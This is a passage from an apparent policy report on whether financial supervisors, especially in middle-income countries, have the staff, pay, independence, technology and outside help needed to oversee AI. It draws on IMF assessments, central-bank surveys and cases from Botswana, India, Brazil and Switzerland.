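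Other factors could produce the same pattern. A country with stable politics may have both independent supervisors and sound banks, and an index of the rule of law captures only part of that stability. Causation could also run the other way. When banks are sound, ministers have little reason to pressure the supervisor, and assessors can miss failings that a crisis would reveal. The estimate also seems too large, since it is hard to believe that moving up one grade on staffing and independence would almost triple the safety of the average bank. The result is consistent with the view that institutional conditions matter, but it is too weak to predict what a country would gain by improving them.

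### What changed in 20 years

In 2005 IMF staff examined the first 60 completed reviews under the Financial Sector Assessment Program. About half of the reports on middle- and low-income countries recommended strengthening supervisory staff through better personnel policies or training. About half of all the reports, rich countries included, recommended better governance of the oversight agencies, including their independence, funding and staffing. The IMF staff noted that a lack of resources, and sometimes an acute shortage of skills, often kept regulators from meeting their objectives.

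That closely resembles the 2023 findings, but the two can't be compared to measure change over time. The 2005 exercise counted recommendations in executive summaries and summary tables, so it missed any staffing problem that reviewers mentioned only in the body of a report. The later studies used grades and full comments. The Basel Committee also raised its standard in 2006 and again in 2012, so a country whose supervision had not changed could receive a lower grade in the second period.

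Demand for skills grew as well. In 2005 several reports on emerging markets said supervisors might need training for the then-new Basel accord. By 2023 Adrian and colleagues were worried about cyberattacks, digital banking, climate risk and lending outside the banks. The IMF gives technical help on financial supervision to an average of more than 70 countries a year, and at least some of it has probably worked. Supervisors now widely use stress tests, which estimate how banks would cope with a severe shock and were far less common 20 years ago. They have learned a good deal but still lack the skills they need for new problems.

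That is a problem for gradualists, whose plan assumes that an agency can catch up in stages. It is less of a problem for a narrower version of their plan, in which the agency learns one method well and doesn't try to follow the whole field.

### Botswana, India and Brazil

The IMF's *Botswana Financial Sector Assessment Program Detailed Assessment of Observance* (2024) shows how these weaknesses combine in one middle-income country. Assessors from the IMF and the World Bank visited in late 2022. The central bank's supervision department oversaw three state banks, 53 currency exchange businesses, a microfinance lender and the country's commercial banks, nearly all of which were foreign-owned. The assessors found its staff experienced and highly committed, but graded Botswana materially non-compliant on Principle 2.

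Botswana's central bank struggles to attract and keep qualified people because it must follow the government's wage policy and can't pay what specialists earn elsewhere. The bank sets its own budget, and its supervision department can draw on other departments' unspent funds once it has used its own share. The department lacked experts in liquidity, market risk, interest rate risk and information technology. The bank trains its staff and may hire outside experts, provided they keep what they learn confidential.

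The assessors found no sign that politicians had interfered in supervision, but the law left room for it. A minister could overrule the central bank if an applicant appealed against its refusal of a licence, several other decisions needed a minister's approval, and the finance ministry's most senior official sat on the central bank's board. No law guaranteed that examiners' costs would be covered if they were sued over work done in good faith.

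Botswana also shows the gap between having rules and supervising banks. Its minimum capital requirements were well above the Basel level, and the average bank comfortably exceeded them. The central bank had the power to set different requirements for riskier banks but applied the same capital and liquidity requirements to all commercial banks. It used persuasion more often than its legal powers.

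The supervision of models had the same weakness. Banks in Botswana used internal models to estimate how much to set aside for bad loans. The central bank relied on accounting standards and external auditors to ensure these amounts were adequate, and set no minimum of its own. The assessors warned that poor data and mistaken assumptions could distort the results. A supervisor in this position would have trouble with the shopkeeper's case, because the fault there also lies somewhere in the data, the model or the bank's use of them.

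The previous assessment, in 2007, had recommended changing the Banking Act of 1995 to give the central bank broader and stronger powers. Fifteen years later the assessors found the Act still in force, though a draft replacement was at an advanced stage. The draft would cover staff legal costs.

India offers a more encouraging case. According to Indian Cooperative's *WB's FSA Report lauds RBI oversight, flags undercapitalized Co-op Banks* (2025), the World Bank commended the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, for greatly extending its oversight of cooperative banks since 2017. The Reserve Bank had unified the regulation and supervision of all the institutions it oversees, and had set up a separate enforcement department so that similar violations would receive similar penalties. The department addresses the hesitation that assessors found elsewhere, because the supervisors who have to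 get along with a bank no longer decide its penalty. The World Bank still found some cooperative banks short of capital.

The Reserve Bank of India also reported that a graded World Bank assessment had found sound overall observance of the international principles for insurance supervision. The credit for that belongs to India's separate insurance regulator, and the finding is weak evidence of how well the central bank supervises banks.

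Dordevic and colleagues single out Brazil's supervisors for basing their assessments of banks on the quality of governance. They also name Ghana's central bank among those that have developed their own way of ranking banks by risk and directing staff to the riskiest. An AI regulator could learn from both, and could begin by asking who in a bank is responsible for a model and whether that person can switch it off. Answering these questions takes experience more than mathematics. The Indian and Brazilian examples show what good organisation can achieve, but they are weak evidence of whether either country can hire machine-learning specialists.

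### Pay and turnover

Hiring seems to be getting harder. *Artificial intelligence and human capital* (Bell, Gadanecz and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), found that nearly 90% of the central banks surveyed had more difficulty recruiting, according to a summary by the research library Altiorem. The hardest posts to fill were in cybersecurity, information technology, financial technology, data science and AI, largely because other employers pay more. An agency needs more or less the same specialists to do black-box testing and to read a developer's safety report.

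Other surveys found milder staffing problems. In a 2025 survey, reported in the trade publication Central Banking's *Supervisors rate resource sufficiency higher than staffing*, 33 institutions rated the adequacy of their supervisory staff 3.5 out of 5 on average, where 5 means very sufficient. Other resources scored 3.7. Supervision officials earned just over $40,000 a year on average. A separate survey that year, reported in Central Banking's *Salary still poses greatest challenge for recruitment*, found that salaries were central banks' biggest obstacle in hiring, though the average score was only 2.9 out of 5, where 5 means severely challenging.

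These findings are compatible because the BIS figure measures a change and the scores measure a level. A central bank can also have enough ordinary examiners and still fail to hire a data scientist. In 2024, two-thirds of 30 central banks had trouble finding people with adequate cybersecurity skills, according to Central Banking's *Most central banks have difficulty hiring skilled cyber security staff*. The agencies also rated themselves, probably against what they are used to, whereas IMF assessors compare them with an international standard.

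Averages also obscure conditions in middle-income countries. Central Banking's *Financial Stability 2024* reports that divisions monitoring risks to the whole financial system were less likely to have sufficient resources at African and lower-middle-income institutions. According to Central Banking, risk-management staff at central banks earn an average of $72,738 in rich countries and $33,464 in upper-middle-income ones. These staff manage the central bank's own risks and don't supervise banks, but their skills are similar to those of supervisors. Lower pay need not be a handicap if local banks also pay less, but it becomes one when specialists can work from home for foreign companies, which programmers can do more easily than bank examiners.

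The average exit rate among the same staff is over 10%. If that is a yearly rate, a department of 200 could cope by replacing about 20 people a year through ordinary recruitment. A specialist team of six would have an almost even chance of losing at least one member within a year, and only a 15% chance of keeping all six for three years. If the person who leaves is the only one who knows how the testing software works, the agency may lose that skill too. The sceptics are right about this risk, although it comes as much from the small size of the team as from high turnover. Sharing a team between two agencies, or requiring staff by contract to document their methods, would reduce the risk without changing salaries.

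AI could relieve some of the shortage. The BIS page for *Artificial intelligence and human capital* (2025) describes assistants that could make existing staff more productive and agents that could take over specific tasks under human oversight. According to Altiorem, the remaining staff would need deeper technical skills to supervise the agents. An agency might then need fewer people to write and run its tests, but it would still need someone who could judge whether the tests were sound.

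### Are central banks a favourable case?

Nearly all of this evidence comes from institutions that start with advantages. Many central banks have their own income, set their own salaries and offer jobs with some prestige. An AI office inside a ministry usually has a yearly budget that the finance ministry can cut, pays civil service wages and answers to a minister who may also want to attract AI companies. If central banks do badly on independence and staffing, such an office would probably do worse.

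The objection is largely right, but the advantages are less common than they seem. Botswana's central bank controls its budget but still can't offer competitive pay. Elsewhere, supervisors collect fees from banks, but politicians decide how to spend them. An agency benefits from its own income only if the law also lets it set salaries.

Doubling the pay of ten specialists from the upper-middle-income average of $33,464 would cost about $335,000 a year. Most middle-income governments could afford that, but a special salary scale annoys every other department, and the finance ministry will worry about similar requests. A government could write the special scale into the law that creates the office, along with cover for legal costs and fixed grounds for dismissing the director, neither of which costs much. There is good reason to include these terms in the first version, before the office has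 opponents, because changing a law later can be slow, as Botswana's long wait for a new Banking Act shows.

The minimalists' simpler answer is to give the work to the central bank or another established regulator. The AI team would then inherit whatever independence, pay and legal protection its host has. That would probably help with hiring, but it would also add to the duties of agencies whose mandates have already been growing. Adrian and colleagues warn against burdening bank supervisors with tasks outside their core work, especially tasks that conflict with keeping banks sound. Insurance supervisors face the same pressure. *The next generation of insurance supervision* (Lopez Moreira, Simon and Yong, 2026), published by the BIS's Financial Stability Institute, deals with finding enough people, money and technology as mandates expand. It is based on a survey of 23 insurance supervisors.

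Checking a bank's loan system fits easily within a bank supervisor's core work, since a lender that misjudges its borrowers will eventually lose money. But a central bank has no authority over hospitals or employers and no staff who understand them, so its work doesn't extend to checking whether a hospital's diagnostic model works or whether an employer's software rejects applicants from one region. A country that relies on its strongest regulator will therefore get its best AI supervision in finance and will still have to find staff for other sectors.

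## Does adopting supervisory technology show an ability to supervise AI?

An agency that cannot hire machine-learning specialists may still learn about AI by using it, as gradualists expect. Financial supervisors are the obvious group to test this on, since many have had supervisory technology (suptech) for years. If the gradualists are right, the number of countries with suptech roughly indicates how many are ready to supervise AI.

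### How many supervisors use suptech

In 2022, 54 financial authorities reported using supervisory technology. By 2025, 197 authorities in 140 countries had at least one tool in operation, according to Wellington and Resch's *How financial regulators are using technology to protect consumers*. The figures come from the Cambridge SupTech Lab, a University of Cambridge group that surveys authorities and helps them develop tools.

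Part of the rise reflects a wider survey. *Making suptech work*, a BIS working paper by Gambacorta, Lauridsen and colleagues (2025), puts the total for 2024 at 171 authorities. But only 139 authorities answered that year's survey, according to the Cambridge SupTech Lab's *State of SupTech Report 2024*, so the total must include some that the Lab knew about from elsewhere, probably from earlier surveys. *The SupTech Pulse Bi-Weekly Newsletter 16*, also from the Lab, says the 2024 report drew on 228 authorities over three years.

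The 2025 total of 197 users has the same problem. CGAP reports that 120 EMDE authorities took part that year and that 53% of EMDE authorities used suptech, which would make about 64 users. The other 133 would have to come from advanced economies, where 85% of authorities used it. That would take more than 150 respondents there, which is more than responded worldwide in 2024. The 197 is almost certainly a running total, which can rise when the Lab first hears from an authority that has had a tool for years.

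Percentages avoid this problem but depend on which authorities answer the survey. Suppose 60 of 90 EMDE respondents have a tool one year, and 30 authorities without one join the survey the next year. The share falls from 67% to 50%, although no authority has given up a tool. The measured gap between richer and poorer countries can therefore widen while the real one narrows. Wellington and Resch write that EMDEs are closing the gap, but we can't tell whether this is true from the 32-point difference between the two groups in 2025.

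In CGAP's main text, the 85% and 53% are the shares of authorities using suptech of any kind, although its summary describes that suptech as "AI-powered". The main text must be right, because it also reports that only 30% of the EMDE authorities were piloting AI tools or using them on a limited scale. Much suptech needs no AI, such as a program that checks banks' returns for missing figures or a portal that processes licence applications.

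AI use is growing from a low base. The 30% was up from 17% a year earlier, and the share of EMDE authorities using generative AI rose from 8% in 2023 to 18% in 2025.

### Which authorities have the most tools

Gambacorta and colleagues used the Lab's 2024 survey to find out what distinguishes heavy users of suptech. Their sample was 112 authorities in 97 countries, about two-thirds of them in EMDEs. Each authority reported which of 104 possible uses of suptech had reached a proof of concept (a trial of whether an idea is feasible), a working prototype or full deployment. The average authority had 4.7 proofs of concept, 2.8 prototypes and 6.9 deployed tools. Many had none, and the most active had 45 deployed.

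Numbers like these reflect two decisions, whether to take up suptech at all and how far to go with it. Gambacorta and colleagues estimated them separately with a hurdle model:

Pr(Y = 0) = π

Pr(Y = y) = (1 − π) × f(y) ÷ (1 − f(0)), for y = 1, 2, 3 and so on

Y is the number of tools at a given stage, and π is the chance that an authority has none. f is the negative binomial, a standard distribution for counts that allows for a few authorities with very many tools. Dividing by 1 − f(0) rescales f to exclude zeros, because π already accounts for them. Suppose 40% of authorities have no deployed tool, and f on its own would give a 20% chance of none and an 8% chance of exactly five. In the model, the chance of exactly five is then 0.6 × 0.08 ÷ 0.8, or 6%.

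The study ran the model once for each stage. It had only one year of data, so it could not follow any tool from trial to deployment, and its results compare authorities at one point in time.

Standalone banking supervisors were about 23 percentage points more likely than central banks to have deployed a supervisory technology tool. Gambacorta and colleagues suggest that supervisors inside a central bank must compete with its other departments for resources. This is a reason for governments to be cautious about housing AI supervision in a central bank.

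A separate, simpler model related AI use to cloud computing and to whether authorities build or buy their tools. The table gives the main results from both models and the number of authorities each result is based on.

| Feature of the authority | Difference associated with it | Authorities in the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Has a dedicated suptech unit | 3.8 more proofs of concept and 6.5 more deployed tools | 112, of which 57 had a unit |
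| Has strategies for digital transformation, data governance and suptech | About 20 to 24 more deployed tools | 112, of which at most 29 had all three |
| Uses a public cloud (computing rented from a commercial provider) | 47 points more likely to use or explore AI than an authority with no cloud | 45, of which five used a public cloud |
| Buys all its tools from outside firms | 62 points less likely to use or explore AI than one that builds its own | 36 |

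The result for suptech units is the most believable, because about half the sample had one. The result for strategies is harder to accept. An authority with just one of the three strategies had eight or nine fewer deployed tools than an authority with none, while one with all three had far more. The model's estimate for the three-way combination is 24. If that is an ordinary interaction effect, it is added to the estimates for single strategies and pairs, and the seven estimates total 47, more tools than any authority in the sample had. Effects in this kind of model don't simply add up, but such a high total is a good reason not to take the size of the estimate literally.

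The findings on cloud computing and in-house development depend on very few authorities. Only five of the 76 that answered the question on AI had fully deployed an AI tool, so one or two different answers could have changed the deployment results considerably. Authorities that bought everything were much less likely to be experimenting with AI, but no less likely to have deployed it.

Causation could also run the other way, because an authority with 30 tools needs a unit to look after them and a strategy to stop departments from buying the same thing twice. Some authorities may have had an energetic governor who arranged all three. The sample also leaves out authorities that gave implausible answers and some small jurisdictions that lack the IMF data needed for the model. Staff numbers came from LinkedIn, checked against official sources, and are probably too low where officials seldom use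 the site.

Among authorities that had deployed at least one tool, those in EMDEs had only about 0.9 fewer than those in advanced economies, after controlling for their other characteristics. The margin of error runs from roughly seven fewer tools to over five more, so the estimate does not establish that the two groups are equal. It is mildly encouraging for poorer countries, though, because it suggests that how authorities are organised may explain some of the difference people attribute to national income.

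The working paper's main limit as evidence about supervising AI is that it counts deployed tools, whether they work well or staff ignore them. Gambacorta and colleagues cite earlier research in which only a few authorities said suptech had become integral to their supervision. Of the 104 uses on the list, only the detection of algorithmic bias clearly involves examining an algorithm that a bank or insurer uses, so an authority could deploy tools for all the others without ever examining a bank's loan system.

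Evidence that suptech changes how banks behave is rarer. Gambacorta and colleagues cite a 2025 study of Brazilian suptech by Degryse, Huylebroek and Van Doornik, which found that supervisory scrutiny reduces banks' risk-taking even without formal enforcement. That is an achievement, but it may make credit harder for some people to get, because the simplest way for a bank to take less risk is to lend less to people whose finances are hard to assess. The shopkeeper may be one of them, and a supervisor whose software measures only the soundness of the loan book would record the refusal of her loan as an improvement.

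### How far supervisors have got with AI

The 2026 survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance asked 130 financial authorities how far they had adopted AI specifically. It suits the question of middle-income countries better than most surveys because its category of emerging market and developing economies (EMDEs) includes only those the World Bank classes as low- or middle-income. Eight of the 79 EMDE authorities (10%) reported advanced use, meaning they were scaling up AI or transforming their work with it, compared with 17 of 51 (33%) in high-income economies. Most EMDE authorities (63%) were still exploring AI or had barely begun. In Latin America and the Caribbean, only 3% had reached the scaling stage.

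These are the authorities' own ratings, and taking part was voluntary. Authorities with nothing to report had less reason to answer, so the true shares are probably lower.

Boeddu and colleagues asked a narrower question and found, similarly, that three of their 27 EMDE authorities, none of them in Africa, used AI to support core supervisory work such as inspections. But in 74% of the authorities, staff were already using generative AI to some extent, mostly to draft and summarise documents. South Africa's two financial supervisors noticed early on that their staff wanted such tools for everyday work and concluded that it would be difficult to stop them, so they concentrated on training and on keeping confidential data out of unapproved tools. This kind of adoption reflects the convenience of chatbots more than the agency's skill.

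Brazil shows what a middle-income supervisor can do with time and money. Its central bank has been building AI tools for supervision since 2018 and has produced about 40 proofs of concept, ten of which have led to tools in regular use. One, ADAM, checks a lender's loan book for unrecognised losses and can analyse up to three million loans. Another extracts what supervisors need from the reports of banks' independent auditors. A committee drawn from several departments sets project priorities, with support from an innovation office. The tools matter most for smaller institutions, since the central bank oversees nearly 1,900 entities and cannot inspect them all closely.

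Long experience seems to matter. In a summary that World Bank staff wrote for the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, the authorities with more advanced uses of generative AI had generally been experimenting with AI for six to eight years. The original study by Boeddu and colleagues gives the figure as five years or more. These are the closest available estimates of how long the gradualists' plan would take. By these figures, an agency that begins in 2027 would reach that stage between 2032 and 2035.

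It is a loose guide, because the finding comes largely from interviews. The early starters also tended to have more money and better data, so starting earlier may not fully explain their lead. Newcomers can also skip some of the early work by using ready-made tools. Boeddu and colleagues found that generative AI built into software an authority already owns was often the easiest way to begin, because it avoided design and prototyping. But staff learn why a model gives wrong answers during those stages.

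Each of the 27 authorities in the World Bank survey could name up to five barriers to adoption. Eighteen named data privacy and security, 18 named internal skills, and 13 named budget and resources. Among the 17 African authorities, internal skills were the most commonly named barrier.

Money and skills are harder to separate than the survey suggests. An authority with a small budget must often pay an outside firm for work that a better-staffed one would do itself, and Boeddu and colleagues found that outsourcing can strain budgets and timetables. Procurement rules add to the difficulty because officials must write selection criteria for something they have never bought and judge suppliers that may not resemble the government's usual contractors. Some authorities received prototypes that did not suit daily use. Others tested an optional tool that few staff used because it was not part of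 any existing procedure.

Legal limits on cloud computing were a major or moderate barrier for 37% of the authorities, while another 37% reported no such barrier. Brazil had to change its rules before it could process data outside the central bank.

Many agencies face more basic problems. The software company Regnology reviewed the work of Mongolia's Financial Regulatory Commission and found that staff used Excel for core tasks and that risk assessment and complaint handling were not digital. Wellington and Resch present the review as a success, and it may well become one, since the commission now has a plan that prioritizes automated reporting. But a regulator that receives complaints on paper will struggle to notice that a bank keeps refusing applicants from one district.

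### From using AI to judging it

There is a reasonable case that adopting supervisory technology helps authorities learn to supervise AI. Boeddu and colleagues argue that authorities with more experience of technology can use that experience to understand how well firms manage their own technological risks. Their best example is chatbots. Several authorities had built them for their staff and had to deal with hallucinations, which are false answers given with apparent confidence. Boeddu and colleagues think this may help explain why 63% of the authorities regarded inaccurate information from AI as at least a medium risk to bank customers.

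Some practical skills also carry over. Staff who build a tool learn to clean data, record which version produced which result, and check a sample of outputs by hand, all of which would be useful in a black-box test of the shopkeeper's bank.

A supervisor can usually check whether its own tools gave the right answer, but it can seldom do so for a bank's. When ADAM flags a loan, supervisors can open the file, apply the accounting rule and, in time, see whether the borrower paid. They cannot do this for the shopkeeper, because the bank refused her a loan and neither the bank nor the supervisor will find out whether she would have repaid it. An examiner has to construct the evidence, for example with matched applications from two districts, and defend the method when the bank disputes it. Building ADAM would help the examiner with the programming but would teach little about what counts as unfair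 treatment or how large a gap justifies an order.

The surveys give little sign that skill in using supervisory technology transfers by itself to supervising AI. Of the regulators in the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's survey, 52% were at least piloting generative AI, but only 24% collected data on how the firms they oversee use AI, and 43% had no plans to begin within two years. Only 16% collected data on the quality and governance of firms' models, and 5% (six of 114) collected data on discrimination and bias, although half of the regulators ranked algorithmic bias among the five greatest risks of AI in finance. CGAP, citing the same survey, reports that 59% of authorities do not monitor AI for bias, but that figure covers only those with no plans to start. Another 36% intended to collect the data but had not yet done so.

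These figures cover rich and poor countries together, and a low number does not always mean a lack of skill. Data on bias are hard to collect, and some authorities may see bias as the job of a data protection or equality body. But finding out which banks use AI, and for what, takes little more than a questionnaire, and bank supervisors can require banks to answer it. An agency with no AI tools of its own could send one next month, so the 24% is more worrying than any figure on suptech.

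The answers would often contain little information. In the same survey, 65% of financial firms said they did not monitor their models for bias or discrimination. The shopkeeper's supervisor might ask for the bank's comparison of districts and learn that none existed. That would still be useful, because she could then order the bank to make one.

Nine of the 17 African authorities surveyed by Boeddu and colleagues listed a lack of internal expertise to assess vendors' AI tools among their top five risks. If an agency cannot tell whether software it is about to buy works, it is unlikely to do better with a bank's software, which it sees less of and which the bank has reasons to present favourably. For risks such as bias or a lack of explanation, about a quarter or more of the authorities could not say how serious the risk was for consumers in their countries.

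Comparing the African authorities with the others is a crude test of the gradualists' claim that using AI builds the capacity to oversee it. The non-African authorities had gone further with AI, so if the claim is right, they should feel better prepared. They did, but only slightly. Four of the ten (40%) said they lacked the systems, resources and processes to monitor AI in the financial sector, against nine of the 17 African authorities (53%). If one more of the ten had given the same answer, the difference would almost have vanished. No authority in either group strongly agreed that it was prepared.

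The type of suptech an authority adopts matters more than the amount. An authority that has built a credit-risk model, tested it against later losses and fixed its faults has done much of what it would ask of a bank. Staff probably learn less when the authority buys a finished product, although some authorities told Boeddu and colleagues that working with outside firms had added to their staff's knowledge. One authority places data scientists in its supervisory teams so that examiners learn what a model can do and data scientists learn what examiners need. An agency that wanted its suptech budget to prepare it for AI supervision could go further and make its first project a tool for testing banks' loan systems. Few seem to have done this, and the authorities surveyed by the World Bank mostly plan to use AI for collecting data, forecasting risks and inspections.

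### AI agents in place of scarce staff

AI agents might help regulators cope with the shortage of specialists. These systems work towards a goal in several steps with little human direction, and they can read documents and write and run programs. In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's survey, 28% of regulators were at least piloting agents, compared with 52% of financial firms. Brazil's central bank prefers a separate agent for each task, which it has found more efficient than one agent that does several.

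The authorities interviewed by Boeddu and colleagues want agents to complement human judgment, not replace it. But where an agency has nobody who can do the work, it is easy to argue for letting an agent do it, since even a mediocre agent might be better than no examination. An agent could run the whole matched-pair test on the shopkeeper's bank overnight. It could also read a developer's safety report and list the languages its tests covered.

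The usual objection is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly. CGAP lists it among the main risks for supervisors who adopt AI. Boeddu and colleagues report particular concern about inexperienced supervisors, who may never learn to do the work themselves, and about countries where supervision is not yet well established. So the agencies with the fewest specialists would gain the most from AI agents but be the least likely to notice their errors.

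Having a person approve each result is weak protection when there are many results. If ADAM flagged only 1% of three million loans, supervisors would have 30,000 to review. Someone who must approve hundreds of findings a day, nearly all of them correct, will soon stop reading them closely.

An agency can do better by having an examiner check a random sample without first seeing the AI agent's answers. Suppose the agent reviews 2,000 refused loan applications and the examiner judges 150 of them herself. If she then compares her conclusions with the agent's and finds no errors, the rule of thumb for trials without failures puts the agent's error rate below about 2%, or 40 of the 2,000 files. At 20 files a day, this takes her eight working days. It also keeps her in practice, which matters as much as the statistics. The method requires an examiner who can judge a loan file unaided, but most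 bank supervisors have one.

Sampling will not reveal errors that the examiner shares with the agent, and it helps less when the agent and the bank's system have the same flaw. In the Cambridge survey, most financial firms used OpenAI's models, which were also the most common among regulators, at 48%. If the bank's model misreads statements in a local language, a regulator's agent built on the same model may misread them in the same way and report no problem. A supervisor can reduce this risk by testing with a different developer's model and having a native speaker write some of the cases.

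The supervisor must also be able to explain her decision. If a bank challenges an order, she has to give reasons that a court or an appeals body can examine, and "the agent found a gap" is not one. A matched-pair test meets this requirement fairly well, because anyone can rerun the applications and count the refusals. Agents are also best suited to this kind of work, because a person with modest technical skill can check the result.

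Judging a developer's safety evidence is different because the most important fault in a report may be a test that the developer never ran. An agent's summary of the report can make a reader more confident without making her better informed. An agent can help by comparing the report with a list of tests that a competent reviewer would expect, but somebody has to write that list, and the agencies that most need it lack a competent reviewer.

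## Can vendors and external auditors make up for missing staff?

An agency that lacks a competent reviewer can hire one from outside, as bank supervisors have long done. The Basel Core Principles permit this as long as the supervisor remains responsible for the result. *Detailed Assessment of Observance Basel Core Principles for Effective Banking Supervision* (Seal and O'Doherty 2025), an IMF review of Switzerland, lists the conditions. The supervisor must define the expert's task in writing, check that the expert is suitable and the work is reliable, ensure confidentiality, take into account anything that might bias the expert, and require the expert to report serious problems promptly.

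Supervisors mostly use four kinds of outside help. The details vary by country, but the usual arrangements are these:

| Outside expert | Who pays | Who picks the expert | Who owns the findings | Skill the supervisor must keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statutory auditor, who checks a bank's accounts and in some countries its compliance with banking rules | The bank | The bank, from licensed firms | The auditor keeps its working papers; the bank gets the report, and so does the supervisor if the work covers banking rules | Noticing what a report leaves out, and inspecting some banks itself |
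| Reviewer whom the supervisor orders a bank to accept | Usually the bank | The supervisor, or the bank with its approval | The supervisor, with a copy for the bank | Asking a precise question and recognising an evasive answer |
| Consultant | The supervisor or a donor | The supervisor or the donor | The supervisor, if the contract provides for it | Checking a sample of the work and carrying on after the consultant leaves |
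| Software vendor | The supervisor | The supervisor, under procurement rules | The supervisor owns its data and results, and the vendor usually owns the code | Testing the tool on cases with known answers, and moving to another supplier |

The bank's statutory auditor would probably never look at the shopkeeper's application, because one refused loan doesn't affect the accounts. The banking supervisor could order the bank to pay an outside firm for a matched test of the two districts. It could also hire a consultant to design the test for its own staff, or buy software that runs it. Ordering a review takes less skill than doing one, but the supervisor still needs someone who can specify what to test. If it asks only whether the system is fair, the firm will choose the version of that question that is easiest to answer.

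Supervisors can also order a review to put pressure on a bank that is slow to fix its faults. Adrian and colleagues note that after Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, a Federal Reserve review listed a compulsory independent review among the steps supervisors could have taken.

### How Switzerland uses auditors

Switzerland gives more supervisory work to private firms than most rich countries do. Licensed firms carry out regular "regulatory audits" for the Swiss Financial Market Supervisory Authority (FINMA). They assess a bank's risks, check whether it follows the rules and often verify that it has fixed earlier faults. A FINMA unit then checks the quality of the audits.

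The bank pays for the regulatory audit and usually hires the firm that audits its accounts. The bank can therefore negotiate the two fees together, and a firm that writes a harsh regulatory report risks losing both contracts. The firm is not allowed to do consultancy for the same bank. But FINMA, the Swiss regulator, can require separate teams for the two audits only in specific cases, so both audits may miss the same problem.

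The IMF has criticised this system for years, and its 2019 review warned of the auditors' conflicts of interest. Auditors had often validated the largest banks' own risk models, so the capital that protected the public depended partly on checks by firms the banks paid.

FINMA's resources stayed broadly constant between 2012 and 2021 and have since grown by about 10% a year. In 2024 it had 695 staff to oversee banks, insurers and markets in one of the world's main financial centres. Seal and O'Doherty attribute the restraint on resources to strong industry lobbying and a political culture that favours cheap, light regulation, and think the same culture sustained the use of audit firms. Having auditors available probably made it easier to put off hiring.

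The IMF team that visited in late 2024 found that the audits varied in quality. FINMA had several times discovered problems the regulatory auditors had missed. FINMA staff thought reports were notably better when FINMA itself had appointed the auditor or investigator. The bank still paid in those cases, which suggests that who chooses the expert and sets the task matters more than who pays.

The comparison is imperfect, however. FINMA's own staff made it, and FINMA wants the power to appoint all regulatory auditors. Supervisors also tend to order a special review when they already suspect a problem, and a reviewer who knows where to look will find more.

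A better contract would not solve everything, because a regulatory audit checks whether controls exist and whether the bank follows the rules, not whether the bank could withstand a bad year or is well managed. Auditors acknowledged in documents they gave FINMA that they could not comment on management failings. FINMA's supervisors were reluctant to ask for broader audits because they expected the banks to pay more and the audits to tell FINMA nothing new.

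The IMF's *Switzerland Financial System Stability Assessment* (2025) recommends that FINMA choose, oversee and pay the auditors, and that it rely on them less. Seal and O'Doherty see this as a step towards FINMA doing all on-site work itself. They acknowledge the auditors' skills, noting that audit firms have more cybersecurity specialists to draw on. FINMA's response to the review, *FSAP report 2025 by the International Monetary Fund* (2025), highlights the advice to do its own on-site reviews and add staff.

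### What Credit Suisse does and doesn't show

Credit Suisse, Switzerland's second-largest bank, collapsed in March 2023. The evidence for blaming its auditors is weak, because FINMA had also inspected the bank directly. According to Investment Executive's *A series of unfortunate events doomed Credit Suisse*, FINMA carried out 108 on-site reviews there between 2018 and 2022, which produced 382 recommendations. FINMA classed 113 of these as high-risk or critical. Seal and O'Doherty conclude that FINMA clearly understood the bank's weaknesses and acted on them repeatedly, but without enough legal force.

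FINMA (2023) blames Credit Suisse's managers, whose errors and repeated scandals led clients and investors to lose confidence in the bank. A committee of the Swiss Parliament (2024) held 79 hearings and also blamed the bank's directors and executives, finding that they had defied numerous interventions. It did not find that misconduct by the authorities had caused the crisis.

FINMA also maintained that it had exhausted its legal powers, a claim that supported its request for more. The committee was less sure, and regretted that FINMA had never declared Credit Suisse's leaders unable to guarantee proper conduct of the business. It also could not understand why FINMA had eased the bank's capital requirements in 2017. Without that relief, the bank would have fallen slightly short of its requirements in 2021 and well short in 2022.

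Still, FINMA's powers were weak. In practice it could take formal action only after a bank broke a rule or came close to insolvency, and an appeal normally suspended its orders. One large bank fought a capital charge through the courts from 2016 until it lost in 2024. An AI agency in the same position could commission a good audit of a bank's loan system and still wait years for the bank to act on it.

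Reliance on auditors may have done harm indirectly. The IMF expects more staff and fewer external audits to make FINMA more willing to act, and the parliamentary committee wants changes to the rules on audit oversight. Generous risk models may also have made Credit Suisse's capital look stronger than it was. But the case against Swiss auditors is based on their record at all banks, especially the smaller ones that FINMA seldom visits. It would be much the same if Credit Suisse had survived.

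### Relying on auditors in poorer countries

A middle-income supervisor can come to rely on auditors almost by default. Botswana's central bank, for example, left it to external auditors to check that banks set aside enough for bad loans. This arrangement is looser than the Swiss one. The auditors' main duty was to establish whether the accounts followed accounting standards, and an estimate of loan losses can follow those standards even if it is based on poor data.

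Brazil's central bank also uses auditors' reports, but it can compare them with the results of ADAM, its own tool for examining loan books. When the two disagree, supervisors know which files to examine. Brazil's arrangement is the better model for an AI regulator, although it took years to build the tools and a staff able to use them.

### Dependence on software vendors

Vendors sell supervisors equipment as well as expertise. Most of the 27 EMDE authorities surveyed by Boeddu and colleagues outsource critical computing and AI infrastructure, typically to a small set of global vendors. A little over half listed excessive reliance on vendors among their top five risks in using AI.

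Dependence on a vendor is hard to undo if an authority buys an opaque system and has neither the source code nor staff who can retrain the model. Some authorities have required their cloud providers to agree in advance to help them move to a competitor quickly. Boeddu and colleagues also recommend contracts that require the vendor to train the authority's staff, develop the tool jointly and hand it over in stages. One African authority paid an outside firm to develop the trial version of a customer chatbot but planned to run it on its own premises so that no vendor would hold the data.

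Authorities disagree about how much to trust foreign suppliers. One worried that a cloud provider's home government could force the provider to share information or cut off the service. Another trusted large technology companies from countries with strong privacy rules more than the protection available in its own country.

In the survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 69% of respondents used OpenAI's models. That figure combines financial firms, AI vendors and regulators, and respondents could name several suppliers, so it measures use more than dependence. The share was 74% among financial firms in EMDEs and 48% among regulators. If regulators and firms chose their suppliers independently, the chance that a given regulator and a given EMDE firm both used OpenAI would be 0.48 × 0.74, or about 36%. Concentration worried 43% of regulators, compared with 28% of the industry.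 But only a small share of regulators collected data on which outside AI suppliers their firms depended on, and nearly half had no plans to start within two years.

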